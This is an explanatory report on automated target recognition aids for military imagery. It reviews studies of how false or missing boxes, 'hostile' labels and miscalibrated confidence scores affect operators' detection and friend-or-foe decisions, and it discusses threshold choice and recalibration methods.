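Missing icons never made participants overlook more tanks than they did without the aid, even when three-quarters of the tanks had no icon. False icons did, even at a fairly low error rate. Participants shown false icons were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those with missing icons, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. False icons did more harm when the objects were far away and hard to check.

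There was no single level of reliability below which an aid became harmful. Earlier meta-analyses had put the limit at about 70%, but Monfort (2017) points out in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* that this figure is an average over very different kinds of study. In the tank experiment, an aid that missed 75% of targets was safe to use, while one with far fewer errors did harm if those errors were false marks.

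The participants shown false marks could have found every tank by clicking on every icon, but they missed tanks that had icons and clicked on houses that had them. Since both kinds of error increased, the false marks seem to have made participants worse at telling tanks from houses, not just more or less willing to click.

Monfort and colleagues think that the participants who saw false marks gave up. They spent less time on each scene as false marks increased, whereas the other group searched for longer as more marks went missing. But the design may explain part of the difference between the groups. Each set of nine scenes contained 36 objects that were either tanks or falsely marked houses. At 25% reliability, the group with false marks had only 9 tanks to find, while the other group had 36. Fewer tanks require fewer clicks and less time, and people tend to miss targets more often when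 they are rare.

Despite the difference in performance, trust and reported workload changed by similar amounts in both groups, although the group with missing marks felt more mentally drained after searching for longer. People with false marks apparently didn't realise how much worse they were doing. In the aquarium study, by contrast, trust fell from 64 to 29 with false boxes and to 24 with missing ones. Those errors were easy to see because the false boxes were at random places in clear photographs.

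Ease of checking may also explain why false boxes did less harm in the aquarium. Even with twice as many boxes as creatures, workers counted better than they did unaided, and they made similar errors whether boxes were false or missing. Research on other tasks is mixed too. Monfort and colleagues cite two studies in which misses and false alarms did about equal harm, and one in which people trusted an aid prone to false alarms more than one prone to misses. They also cite a search experiment by de Visser and Parasuraman in which an aid that missed as many as 70% of targets still improved performance.

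Soldiers in combat would have better reasons to keep searching than students working for course credit. Monfort and colleagues expect that soldiers could cope with false marks for a while but would tire from the extra effort on a long watch, though the study did not test this. Each participant also saw only one kind of error, whereas a real detector makes both kinds.

### False boxes on real radar images

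*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, a US Air Force study by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), had 12 volunteers look for a Scud launcher in real images from an F-15E fighter's radar. The boxes came from a real algorithm. None of the volunteers had used radar operationally, though nine had taken part in similar studies. Each image also contained a communications van and a truck that resembled the launcher.

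Volunteers judged 180 images with boxes and the same 180 without. The algorithm looked for bright clusters but did not classify them, and the researchers put boxes on its four strongest candidates in each image. A third of the images had no box on a vehicle, another third had one box on the launcher and one on the truck, and the rest had a box on each of the three vehicles. Overall, only one box in six was on the launcher.

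| Display | Launcher located | Time for correct answers | Volunteers' confidence (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 79% | 5.4 s | 4.1 |
| Boxes, all images | 79% | 5.5 s | 4.4 |
| Boxes on no vehicle | 71% | 8.3 s | 3.9 |
| Boxes on launcher and truck | 80% | 5.0 s | 4.7 |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 88% | 4.2 s | 4.7 |

On average, the boxes made volunteers more confident but not more accurate or faster. The mismatch between confidence and accuracy was greatest at the site with the most clutter, where low pines and bushes produced confusing radar returns. Without boxes, volunteers there found the launcher 63% of the time and rated their confidence at 3.1. When the launcher and truck had boxes, they found it 53% of the time and rated their confidence at 4.3.

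See and colleagues consider the extra confidence a benefit because operators have to make decisions under difficult conditions. The benefit is doubtful unless accuracy also improves, because an operator who feels surer of a wrong answer has less reason to look again or ask a colleague.

They also conclude that boxes are worse than nothing when all of them are false. The results are consistent with this, but they compare the third of images that had only false boxes with the unaided average for all images. Scenes in which the algorithm missed every vehicle may also have been harder for people, so the false boxes may not have caused the whole drop from 79% to 71%. A fairer test would compare the same images with and without boxes.

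The results for each site again suggest that people can reject false boxes when the target is easy to see. On open ground, volunteers found the launcher in every image where all four boxes were false. At the most cluttered site, they found it in 51% of such images, and correct answers took 14.5 seconds, compared with about 8.5 seconds unaided.

Studies reviewed by See and colleagues give some idea of how many false marks people can tolerate. In a 1986 radar simulation by Jauer and colleagues, the probability of picking the right target was 0.67 without marks, 0.93 with marks but no false ones, 0.90 with one false mark per image, and 0.67 with three. Fulkerson (1980) found that people did better with one false mark per image than with no aid, but could not show a difference between one and four. More than four distracted his participants, although they also found it disconcerting to have too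 few. In a 1997 experiment by Entin and Entin, an aid that caught 90% of targets improved accuracy even with a false-alarm rate of 40%, but decisions took about 25% longer than without it.

### Expert analysts who know the reliability

Unlike the volunteers in the radar study, the 12 participants in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007) knew how often the boxes would be wrong. They were expert radar analysts from the Israeli Air Force. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some of them targets, and red boxes marked the objects that a simulated detector had picked. The researchers told the analysts whether 80%, 50% or 33% of the boxes in a block of 12 images were correct. For each block, the analysts also judged mirror images of the same scenes without boxes.

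The table gives the analysts' average hit and false-alarm rates. The criterion, c, is calculated from these averages with the formula given earlier. A lower c means the analysts were more willing to say "target".

| Share of rectangles correct | Hits: with / without rectangles | False alarms: with / without | Criterion c: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% / 58% | 27% / 18% | 0.03 / 0.37 |
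| 50% | 69% / 69% | 23% / 24% | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| 33% | 52% / 66% | 21% / 26% | 0.38 / 0.12 |

Analysts marked more objects of both kinds with the 80% detector and fewer of both with the 33% detector. Setter and colleagues found no clear effect of the detector's reliability on sensitivity, and conclude that the rectangles changed the analysts' criterion for marking objects but not their ability.

The finding on sensitivity is less certain than the finding that the criterion changed. With only 12 analysts, a small gain or loss in sensitivity could easily go undetected. The published table is also inconsistent about whether sensitivity was higher with or without the rectangles, although the differences are no larger than about 0.25. The sizes of the other effects are uncertain too, because the analysts' unaided hit rate varied from 58% to 69% between blocks.

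The result at 33% suggests that operators may not be able to simply ignore a poor detector. The experts knew that two-thirds of the rectangles were wrong, yet the share of targets they found was 14 percentage points lower than without rectangles. Knowing the reliability made them more cautious, so they missed more real targets.

Monfort and colleagues' participants reacted differently to false marks, with more misses and more false alarms. They were novices and did not know the exact reliability, but the tasks also differed in too many other ways to identify the cause.

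### Choosing a confidence threshold

Lowering the confidence threshold reduces the number of missing boxes but increases the number of false ones. Huegli and colleagues note in a paper on visual inspection that designers usually prefer a lenient setting, which catches more targets. The tank experiment is a reason for caution, because false marks also made people worse at finding the real targets.

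What matters in the end is what the operator reports:

missed vehicles = T(1 − a) + U(1 − u)

false reports = F × b

T is the number of true boxes, F the number of false boxes and U the number of unmarked vehicles. The operator accepts a fraction a of the true boxes and a fraction b of the false ones, and finds a fraction u of the unmarked vehicles. In the first section's example of 10 vehicles, T = 8, F = 4 and U = 2 at a threshold of 0.5, and T = 5, F = 1 and U = 5 at a threshold of 0.8.

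Suppose first that the operator performs equally well at both thresholds, with a = 0.95, b = 0.25 and u = 0.60. Then suppose that the extra false boxes at the 0.5 threshold reduce a to 0.85 and u to 0.40. These values are only illustrative.

| Threshold | Operator | Missed vehicles | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Unaffected by false boxes | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | Unaffected by false boxes | 1.20 | 1.00 |
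| 0.5 | Less accurate because of false boxes | 2.40 | 1.00 |

If the false boxes do not affect the operator, the lower threshold prevents 1.05 misses but adds 0.75 false reports. It is then the better choice if a miss is more than about 0.7 times as harmful as a false report. If the false boxes make the operator less accurate, the lower threshold produces more misses as well as more false reports, so it is the worse choice however harmful each error is. Precision and recall alone can't show which case applies. Finding out requires measuring operators' own misses and false reports at each threshold, with scenes as difficult as the real ones.

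Where there is a trade-off between missed targets and false reports, the right threshold depends on what happens after the operator says "target". The Air Force collected its Scud images for a system in which radar picks out places for an infrared sensor to examine. A false report at the radar stage takes up a few seconds of the infrared sensor's time, while a missed launcher may drive away, so a low threshold makes sense. If the next step is to fire, a false report can kill civilians, and a higher threshold or an independent check is easier to justify. An analyst who counts aircraft for a weekly report may care about both errors equally. The type of target also matters, because missing a supply truck is less serious than missing an air-defence launcher that can shoot down the next aircraft.

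Some developers plan to let operators adjust the threshold to suit the mission. Monfort and colleagues expect soldiers to set it too low, because a missed threat seems more dangerous than a few extra marks to check. Participants in their experiment trusted both kinds of aid about equally, so soldiers might not notice that the extra marks were making them miss more. Monfort and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how far operators can lower the threshold, training them in the effects, or both.

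## What should a class label say, and how can it mislead?

A correctly placed box can still have the wrong label. The detector may mislabel a vehicle as a similar type, or its list of labels may not include the object in the image. The list may also include labels such as "hostile" that an image alone can't justify.

### A fixed list of classes

A detector can use only the labels its developers chose before training. If the list is "truck, tank, launcher", a combine harvester has no correct label, so the detector will either leave it without a box or give it one of those three names.

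The outcome depends partly on how the detector converts raw scores into confidence scores. The detector described in the first section applies a separate sigmoid to each class. Many classifiers use the softmax function instead, which makes the scores add up to 1:

softmax(xᵢ) = e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + … + e^xₙ)

The following raw scores are invented to show the difference.

| Object and function | Truck | Tank | Launcher |
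|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, raw scores | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Truck, sigmoid | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Truck, softmax | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Harvester, raw scores | −2.0 | −3.5 | −3.9 |
| Harvester, sigmoid | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Harvester, softmax | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so the harvester gets the same 0.73 for "truck" as the real truck. With sigmoids, all the harvester's scores are low, so a threshold of 0.5 hides its box. Detectors that use softmax usually have an extra "background" class to handle such cases.

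Either method can mislead the operator. A harvester that looks enough like a launcher can get a high raw score for "launcher", and then both functions produce a confident wrong label. If all its scores are low, the box disappears and the field looks empty on the screen. Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, cite a finding by Dhamija and colleagues that current algorithms perform poorly in "open-set" conditions, where objects appear that the training data did not cover.

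This is a particular danger when the list contains only military classes, because the detector can then only mislabel an ambulance or a mobile crane, or leave it unlabelled. Developers can add common look-alikes as classes, though no list will cover everything. It also helps if operators know what is on the list, because the label "launcher" is more informative when "crane" was also an option.

### Coarse and fine labels

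Every launcher is a vehicle, so any box correctly labeled "launcher" could also be correctly labeled "vehicle", though a box correctly labeled "vehicle" may not contain a launcher. For the same set of boxes, the more specific label can therefore never be correct more often than the general one.

Suppose that a detector labels 100 boxes "launcher" in a day's imagery. Of these, 40 contain launchers, 50 contain cranes and other trucks, and 10 contain rocks or sheds. The developer could truthfully report a precision of 0.40 for these boxes, counting only launchers as correct, or 0.90, counting any vehicle as correct.

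The fine label still saves work, because an analyst who wants launchers has 100 boxes to check instead of 1,000. But the analyst skips the other 900 boxes and so misses any launchers labelled "truck". If 10 of the 50 launchers that have boxes are labelled this way, the analyst can find at most 40.

Specific labels are also harder to check. Recognising a vehicle's type takes three times as much detail as detecting it, by the NATO rule of thumb in the first section. An operator whose image is just detailed enough to detect a vehicle can confirm "vehicle" but not "launcher". The "launcher" label may still be right, because the detector sometimes receives better data than the screen shows, but the operator can only trust it or disregard it.

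One solution is to show the most specific label that the scores support. Suppose the detector gives a box these probabilities: launcher 0.45, cargo truck 0.30, crane 0.17, not a vehicle 0.08. The three vehicle classes add up to 0.92. If a label must have a probability of at least 0.80 to be shown, the display would show "vehicle 0.92" instead of "launcher 0.45". A second line could read "possibly launcher", since a 45% chance of a missile launcher is worth a closer look. The sum is valid only if the classes exclude one another and the scores are true probabilities, so separate sigmoid scores can't be added this way.

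### What the image shows and what someone has to infer

An image can show a truck or a rifle, but whether the person holding the rifle is hostile depends on facts outside the image, such as who controls the area and where friendly patrols are. An image is even less able to show that someone is a "combatant", because that is a legal status.

Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of Canadian defence research, describes how a soldier judges whether someone is hostile. In the project's model, each piece of evidence moves the soldier closer to or further from a threshold for treating someone as hostile. Seeing a person, then a uniform, then an AK-47 may raise the soldier's suspicion at each step, but recognising the man as a member of the Afghan National Police lowers it. Throughout this sequence, "person with rifle" would have been a correct label for him and "hostile" a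 wrong one.

A score attached to "hostile" makes the problem worse, because it combines two uncertainties. Suppose the detector is 95% sure of the rifle, and 60% of people with rifles in the district are hostile. If the software ignores all other evidence, the combined figure is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. At a police checkpoint, where perhaps 5% of armed people are hostile, the same image gives 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. An operator who sees only "hostile 0.57" can't tell which assumption about the area went into the number, or correct it with better information.

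When a detector learns "hostile" directly from images, the label depends on which equipment somebody judged hostile when sorting the training pictures, possibly for a different war. Equipment is an unreliable guide to allegiance because, as Bryant notes, friendly, neutral and enemy forces increasingly use similar or identical equipment. *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS, describes systems that compare a target's heat, sound and radio emissions with a library and then classify it as "potentially" friend, foe or neutral. A match reveals the crew's allegiance only if just one side uses that equipment.

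Bryant also reports an experiment in which such cues became ambiguous. Participants in a first-person simulation had to shoot only enemies, and could tell them from friends by uniform, equipment and the response of an identification system. When friends might have a conspicuous feature that normally belonged to enemies, participants tended to shoot more friends. When enemies' features were ambiguous, they shot fewer enemies but no more friends. A "hostile" label based on a rifle or a type of vehicle is therefore most dangerous where friendly forces or police also use it.

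Gardony and colleagues tested a display that showed an inferred identity directly. They reused the friend-or-foe task from their earlier headset experiment, in which soldiers judged an approaching figure by its camouflage, and analysed data from 29 soldiers. One display showed only a box. The other two added an estimate above the box, ranging from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy", with one using a bar and the other a row of ten dots. The estimate came from a simulated algorithm that became more accurate as the figure approached.

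The estimates did not reduce errors overall. With unmixed camouflage, soldiers were normally reluctant to answer "enemy", which Gardony and colleagues attribute to training in avoiding friendly fire. When they did answer "enemy", they were usually right, except when they had an estimate and the figure started far away.

| Display | Wrong "enemy" answers, start at 50 m | Wrong "enemy" answers, start at 75 m |
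|---|---|---|
| Box only | 10% | 18% |
| Box and bar | 10% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 5% | 33% |

Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trusted the estimate more when the figure was hard to see. The estimate was also least accurate then. Soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average, so a distant figure had probably come only a few metres closer by then.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The statistical ranges around these percentages are wide, and the published range for the 39% doesn't include 39%, which suggests a misprint. The researchers also made the task a game, with points to encourage quick decisions. Even so, the result is a reason not to put "enemy" above a figure that the soldier can't yet see clearly.

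### When the mark itself acts as a label

A display can suggest that a vehicle is friendly or enemy without labelling it as either. A detector trained mainly on enemy vehicles may find them more reliably than friendly ones. In that case, even a box without a label hints that the vehicle is an enemy's.

Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, had 28 soldiers find and identify simulated people in an immersive virtual environment by day and by night. The detector was more likely to mark hostile figures in one condition, more likely to mark friendly figures in another, and equally likely to mark either in a third.

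To see how much an operator could learn from a mark, suppose the detector marks 90 of 100 hostile figures and 60 of 100 friendly ones.

| Figures | Hostile | Friendly | Share hostile | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 90 | 60 | 60% | 0.67 |
| Unmarked | 10 | 40 | 20% | 4 |

β (beta), another measure of the observer's criterion, is how many times more likely a hostile figure must be than a friendly one to produce a given impression before the observer answers "hostile". If both errors are equally serious, the best β is the number of friendly figures divided by the number of hostile ones. A soldier who used this detector well would need somewhat less evidence than usual to call a marked figure hostile, and much more for an unmarked one.

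The soldiers' criterion for marked figures changed with the detector's bias, so they used the mark partly as a label. They adjusted their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call "sluggish beta". The detector also helped them find more figures, especially at night. They told friend from foe better among marked figures than among unmarked ones, possibly because they found the marked figures sooner and had longer to study them. In Gardony and colleagues' earlier experiment, where the figure was easy to find without a mark, marks did not reduce friend-or-foe errors.

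Reiner and colleagues suggest telling operators about a known bias so that they can deliberately adjust for it. This works only while the bias stays the same. If the enemy changes uniforms and the detector starts to miss enemy soldiers, a larger share of the marked figures will be friendly, and a soldier who has learned to treat a mark as a sign that someone is hostile will be misled. Developers therefore need to measure recall separately for friendly, hostile and civilian objects, even if the detector has only one class, "person".

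### "Friend" or "unknown"

Some identification aids do not use images. In the system Bryant describes, a device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply means "friend", and no reply means "unknown" because the person could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken.

How often an "unknown" person is an enemy depends on who is in the area. In these invented examples, there are always 100 people.

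| People present | Friends who reply | "Unknown" answers | Enemies among the "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 friends, 50 enemies | 45 | 55 | 91% |
| 50 friends, 50 enemies | 30 | 70 | 71% |
| 50 friends, 10 enemies, 40 civilians | 45 | 55 | 18% |

The device behaves identically in the first and last rows. A soldier could learn on a training range without civilians that "unknown" nearly always means "enemy", but in the town that assumption would be wrong about four times in five.

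In *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied how people use such a system in a simulated task. They worked out the best decision criterion for each condition from the proportion of enemies and the consequences of each error, then compared it with the criterion participants actually used. The difference showed whether participants relied on the system too much or too little. This is a better test than counting how often people agree with the system, because agreeing is often correct.

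According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating how reliable the aid was, and used it more appropriately when the researchers told them its reliability. Those who thought the aid more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. However, their reliance did not closely match their beliefs about its reliability. A second experiment changed how the aid gave its answer and how the user activated it. These changes affected trust but generally not reliance, so asking users whether they trust an "unknown" answer is a poor way to predict how they will use it.

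"No reply" would be a better message than "unknown", because it describes what the device observed. "Unknown" sounds like the result of an assessment, and a soldier under threat may take it to mean "not a friend". The experiments did not compare the two wordings, so this needs testing.

### Labels on a tactical map

Labels matter more once a detection is separated from its image. During Project Convergence Capstone 5, a US Army exercise, soldiers used a drone system that put its detections on a shared map. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* quotes a squad leader who praised the ability to choose which target to "nominate and call for engagement". Someone who receives the nomination may see only a symbol and a word, which makes it much harder to catch a wrong label that the drone's operator could have noticed by looking at the image.

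*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) describes a test of two ways to show on a map how uncertain a target's identity is. One design printed the probabilities in a label beside each target. The other showed a dot that users had to hover over to see the details. The researchers paused a simulated battle at decision points to measure how well users understood the situation, and users understood it best with the label.

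This is probably because people read what is already on the screen and often don't look for the rest. With the dots, users comparing two targets also have to remember the first while opening the second, and a touchscreen has no pointer to hover with. The sample was small, though, and the better result was for what users knew, which doesn't show that they made better decisions. Printed labels will also overlap when a convoy is on the map. One compromise would be to print them only for targets whose identity is in doubt or that somebody is about to nominate. The study did not test a mixed design.

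### Declining to choose a label

Gardony and colleagues mention that a system can show the user an algorithm's estimate of its own uncertainty or use it to reject the label automatically, which is called abstention. An abstaining detector can withhold the name but keep the box, so the operator still knows where to look, whereas a confidence threshold removes the whole box.

When to abstain depends on the costs. If p is the probability that the label is right, L the cost of a wrong label and R the cost of leaving the operator to identify the object, then the label is worth showing when:

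(1 − p)L ≤ R, or p ≥ 1 − R/L

If a wrong label wastes ten minutes of an analyst's time and identifying an unlabelled object takes two, the label should appear only when the probability that it is correct is at least 0.80. If a wrong label could contribute to an attack on civilians, the potential harm is so great that hardly any score would be high enough to justify showing it. But withholding labels too often returns most of the identification work to the operator.

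The rule works for an object that could be a truck or a launcher, where the scores are close together. It is less dependable for the harvester, because an unlisted object can score well above 0.80 as one of the listed classes. Developers can train an "other" class on examples of unlisted objects, but it will mostly catch objects that resemble those examples.

The word "unknown" would then have several meanings on the same screen, and separate wordings would keep them apart:

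| What happened | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| The scores for truck and launcher are close | "Vehicle, type uncertain" |
| The object matches nothing on the list | "Unlisted object" |
| An identification device received no reply | "No reply" |
| Nobody has established whose side the object is on | "Identity unknown" |

The US standard for military map symbols, MIL-STD-2525, already separates an object's type from its allegiance. An icon inside each symbol shows what the object is, and the frame around it shows whose it is: a blue rectangle for a friendly ground unit, a red diamond for a hostile one, green for neutral and yellow for unknown. A tank icon in a yellow frame means the object is known to be a tank but its allegiance is unknown. The standard also includes "assumed friend" and "suspect" for weaker evidence, and "pending" for objects whose identity has not yet been assessed.

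These categories help only if the software passes them on intact. According to FreeTAKTeam's *About MIL-STD-2525 and CoT*, the documentation of an open-source server for tactical maps, MIL-STD-2525 only partly overlaps with CoT, the format such maps use to exchange data. Where the formats allow it, the software could add a new detection to the map as "tank, pending" and turn the frame red only after a person with information beyond the image had judged the tank hostile.

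## Is a detector's confidence score the chance that it is right?

A detector's confidence score is usually not the chance that it is right. A score of 0.90 means a 90% chance only if someone has checked the detector's scores against known objects and corrected them where necessary, and the detector is being used in similar conditions. In a US Air Force test reported in 2021, a program with a supposed confidence of 90% was right about 25% of the time. Objects that the detector misses have no score.

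### What the score measures, and what counts as right

The sigmoid and softmax functions described in earlier sections turn any raw number into a value between 0 and 1, but they don't make that value the probability that the detector is right. The value approximates that probability only if the network has learned to produce suitable raw numbers, and most training aims at the slightly different goal of telling objects apart.

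A detection is right only if both the class and the position are right. In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues count a box as correct if its class matches and its intersection over union with the real object's box exceeds a set value, such as 0.5. They cite evidence that an ordinary confidence score does not directly measure how well a box is placed. A detector can therefore give a high score to a truck it has correctly identified, even if the box is badly placed.

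The overlap rule matters most for small objects. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied people in infrared drone images taken from 60 to 130 metres up, where a person covers about 0.09% of the picture on average. If a box is the right size but sits 2 pixels too far to one side and 1 pixel too high, the intersection over union depends on the size of the person:

| Size of the box | Intersection over union | Right at a limit of 0.5? |
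|---|---|---|
| 32 × 96 pixels | 0.87 | Yes |
| 12 × 19 pixels (the median person) | 0.65 | Yes |
| 4 × 12 pixels (among the smallest) | 0.30 | No |

An operator would probably accept all three boxes. Zhang and Su therefore propose a measure based on distance. For boxes of equal size it is e^(−d/C), where d is the distance between the centres in pixels and C is 15.6 for their images. All three boxes then score 0.87. Of the detections that failed the overlap rule and had no other person nearby, 83.8% passed the distance-based one.

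With a limit of 0.5, the new rule accepts a box whose centre is 10 pixels from the person's, since e^(−10/15.6) is 0.53. If the person is 4 pixels wide and the error is sideways, that box doesn't touch the person. That accuracy may be good enough for a rescue team that only needs to know where to look, but not for an operator who has to pick one person out of a group.

A detector that draws rotated boxes can also get the angle wrong. *RiO-DETRv2* (2026) reports that confidence scores for rotated boxes in aerial images became better calibrated when the detector's estimate of box quality accounted for its uncertainty about the angle.

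*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) argues that the score should match the expected overlap between the box and the object, rather than the chance that the detector is right. A box that certainly contains a car but overlaps the car's true box by 0.74 would then get a score of 0.74. An operator would be wrong to read this as a 26% chance that there is no car.

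### Measuring calibration

Küppers and colleagues call a detector calibrated if, among 100 detections that each score 0.9, 90 are correct. The comparison is with precision, because precision counts only the boxes that the detector produced. To measure how far a detector falls short, testers sort its detections into bins by score and calculate the detection calibration error:

D-ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / N) × |precisionⱼ − mean scoreⱼ|

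Here nⱼ is the number of detections in bin j and N is the total number of detections. The following 100 detections are invented.

| Score bin | Detections | Correct | Precision | Mean score | Gap | Gap × share of detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 50 | 15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
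| All | 100 | 44 | 0.44 | | | 0.135 |

The scores differ from the observed precision by an average of 13.5 percentage points. The gap is largest in the highest-confidence bin, which contains the boxes an operator is most likely to accept without checking. An average can therefore make a detector seem safer than it is.

A score can also have a low error without being useful. If the software gave all 100 boxes a score of 0.44, the error would be zero, but the operator could no longer use the score to tell the better boxes from the worse ones.

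Low-scoring boxes can also make the calibration error misleadingly low. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that detectors produce many detections with scores near zero. Suppose the detector above also produced 900 boxes with a mean score of 0.02, of which 1% were correct. The error over all 1,000 boxes would fall to 0.0225, about a sixth of the previous figure, even though the operator would see the same boxes on the screen.

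Kuzucu and colleagues want testers to measure calibration on the boxes that pass the confidence threshold used in operation. In their comparison of calibration methods, Cal-DETR performed best at a threshold of 0.30, which earlier papers had commonly used, but worse than simple temperature scaling at every other threshold they tried. A supplier's calibration figure is therefore of little use without the threshold at which it was measured.

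The result also depends on whether the average weights every box equally or every image equally. Zhang and Su prefer to weight images equally because operators inspect images, and an image with twenty boxes would otherwise count twenty times as much as an image with one. An analyst who handles boxes one by one from a queue might reasonably prefer to weight boxes equally.

Most of these measures check only the score of the displayed label. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) applies a stricter test, requiring every class score to match the observed frequency of that class. If the detector gives 100 boxes a score of 0.2 for "pedestrian", about 20 should contain pedestrians, even if the label on the screen is something else. A display that adds "possibly launcher" to a vehicle's box needs this stricter calibration.

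### Recalibration

Developers can often correct the scores without retraining the detector. They run it on images in which the objects are known, compare scores with results, and fit a formula that converts the old scores into new ones. Temperature scaling, the simplest such formula, divides each raw score x by a constant T before applying the sigmoid:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/T))

With T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.10 becomes 0.25. A score of 0.50 doesn't change, because its raw score is zero. Temperature scaling can therefore move scores towards 0.50 or away from it, but it can't raise them all or lower them all.

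In the invented table, the scores in all three bins need to be lowered. Platt scaling can do this because it adds a constant as well as multiplying, so the raw score x becomes ax + b. Here is what each method does to the table's mean scores.

| Mean score before | Observed precision | Temperature scaling, T = 2 | Platt scaling, a = 0.63, b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
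| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Calibration error 0.135 | | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Temperature scaling improves the top two bins and makes the lowest one worse. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any series of steps in which a higher original score never gets a lower new score.

Kuzucu and colleagues tested isotonic regression on a detector of everyday objects. The errors below are in percentage points, and average precision is a standard measure of detection accuracy.

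| Method | Calibration error | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.8 | 44.1 |
| Cal-DETR, which builds calibration into training | 8.7 | 44.4 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted to matching images | 1.3 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted to a different image collection | 14.2 | 44.1 |

A simple correction removed nearly all the error in the confidence scores when the images came from the same collection, but made the scores slightly worse when they came from another. Both collections contained ordinary photographs, and images from a test range and a battlefield probably differ more than these did.

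The average precision did not change because recalibration keeps the boxes in the same order. If a rock scores higher than a tank, it will not score lower than the tank afterwards. Recalibration also can't move a badly placed box or add a missing one.

A single formula for all boxes also hides differences between them. Küppers and colleagues found that one detector's calibration error grew towards the edges of the image and varied with the size of the box. If boxes with a score of 0.80 are right 90% of the time in the centre and 70% at the edges, they may look perfectly calibrated overall. To correct for this, they include the box's position and size in the formula. Errors at the edges matter for a drone's camera because a vehicle that drives into view appears there first.

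Results on military radar images are less encouraging than those on photographs. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared calibration methods on 3,671 images from MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military targets. Isotonic regression improved the scores little or made them worse. The small number of images may be part of the reason, because a flexible method can fit chance variation.

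Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, gave an infrared person detector the measured temperature difference between each person and the surroundings. The detector found people slightly more accurately than with matched greyscale data, but its calibration error was 0.142. The error was about 0.05 when they mismatched the temperatures and the images, or removed the absolute temperature scale. Temperature scaling largely removed the part of the error linked to the absolute scale, but the part linked to matching temperatures with images remained. A better sensor input can apparently improve detection while making the confidence scores less trustworthy.

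### Why scores mislead

Overconfidence comes partly from how networks learn. A common training rule applies a penalty of −log p, where p is the network's score for the correct answer. The penalty is 0.105 at a score of 0.90 and 0.010 at 0.99, so training keeps pushing the score up even after the network's answer is right. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the penalty further mainly by making its scores more extreme. Its scores remain extreme on new images, even though it is right less often than on the training images.

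Detectors can be underconfident too. Zhang and Su trained a detector with an extra penalty meant to align its scores with the overlap rule. The rule marked many well-placed boxes on tiny people as wrong, so the penalty lowered their scores. In the lowest-contrast third of images, the calibration error rose from 0.069 to 0.076. A low score on a distant person may therefore reflect the small size of the box rather than a lower chance that a person is there.

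Domain shift is a difference between the conditions a detector was trained or tested in and those it is used in, such as a new sensor, season or viewing angle. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection across domains, such shifts often break calibration. Scores can become too high or too low, and the error can differ by class, object size and part of the image. Lowering every score by a fixed amount when the weather changes would therefore not reliably correct them.

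Zhang and Su showed that changing only the surroundings can change a detector's confidence. They cut out people from low-contrast infrared images and pasted the same pixels into high-contrast ones. After allowing for the effect of pasting itself, the detector's confidence rose by 0.15 on average. When they moved people the other way, it fell by 0.11. They made only 44 and 36 transfers, respectively, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain, but their directions fit the explanation that the detector had learned to recognise people partly by the warm pavements and vehicles around them.

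Using the background to detect people isn't necessarily a fault, since people do walk on pavements, but it becomes one when people and that background no longer appear together. In a related experiment, Zhang and Su randomly altered the brightness and contrast of small blocks in the training images, which weakened the link between people and background. In the low-contrast images, the calibration error fell from 0.073 to 0.049, while detection accuracy hardly changed.

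Most of the other evidence on shift points towards overconfidence. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) compared methods for labelling every pixel of a satellite image and found that they tended to be overconfident in cloudy regions. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns of the same problem in radar detectors when the echoes differ from those in training.

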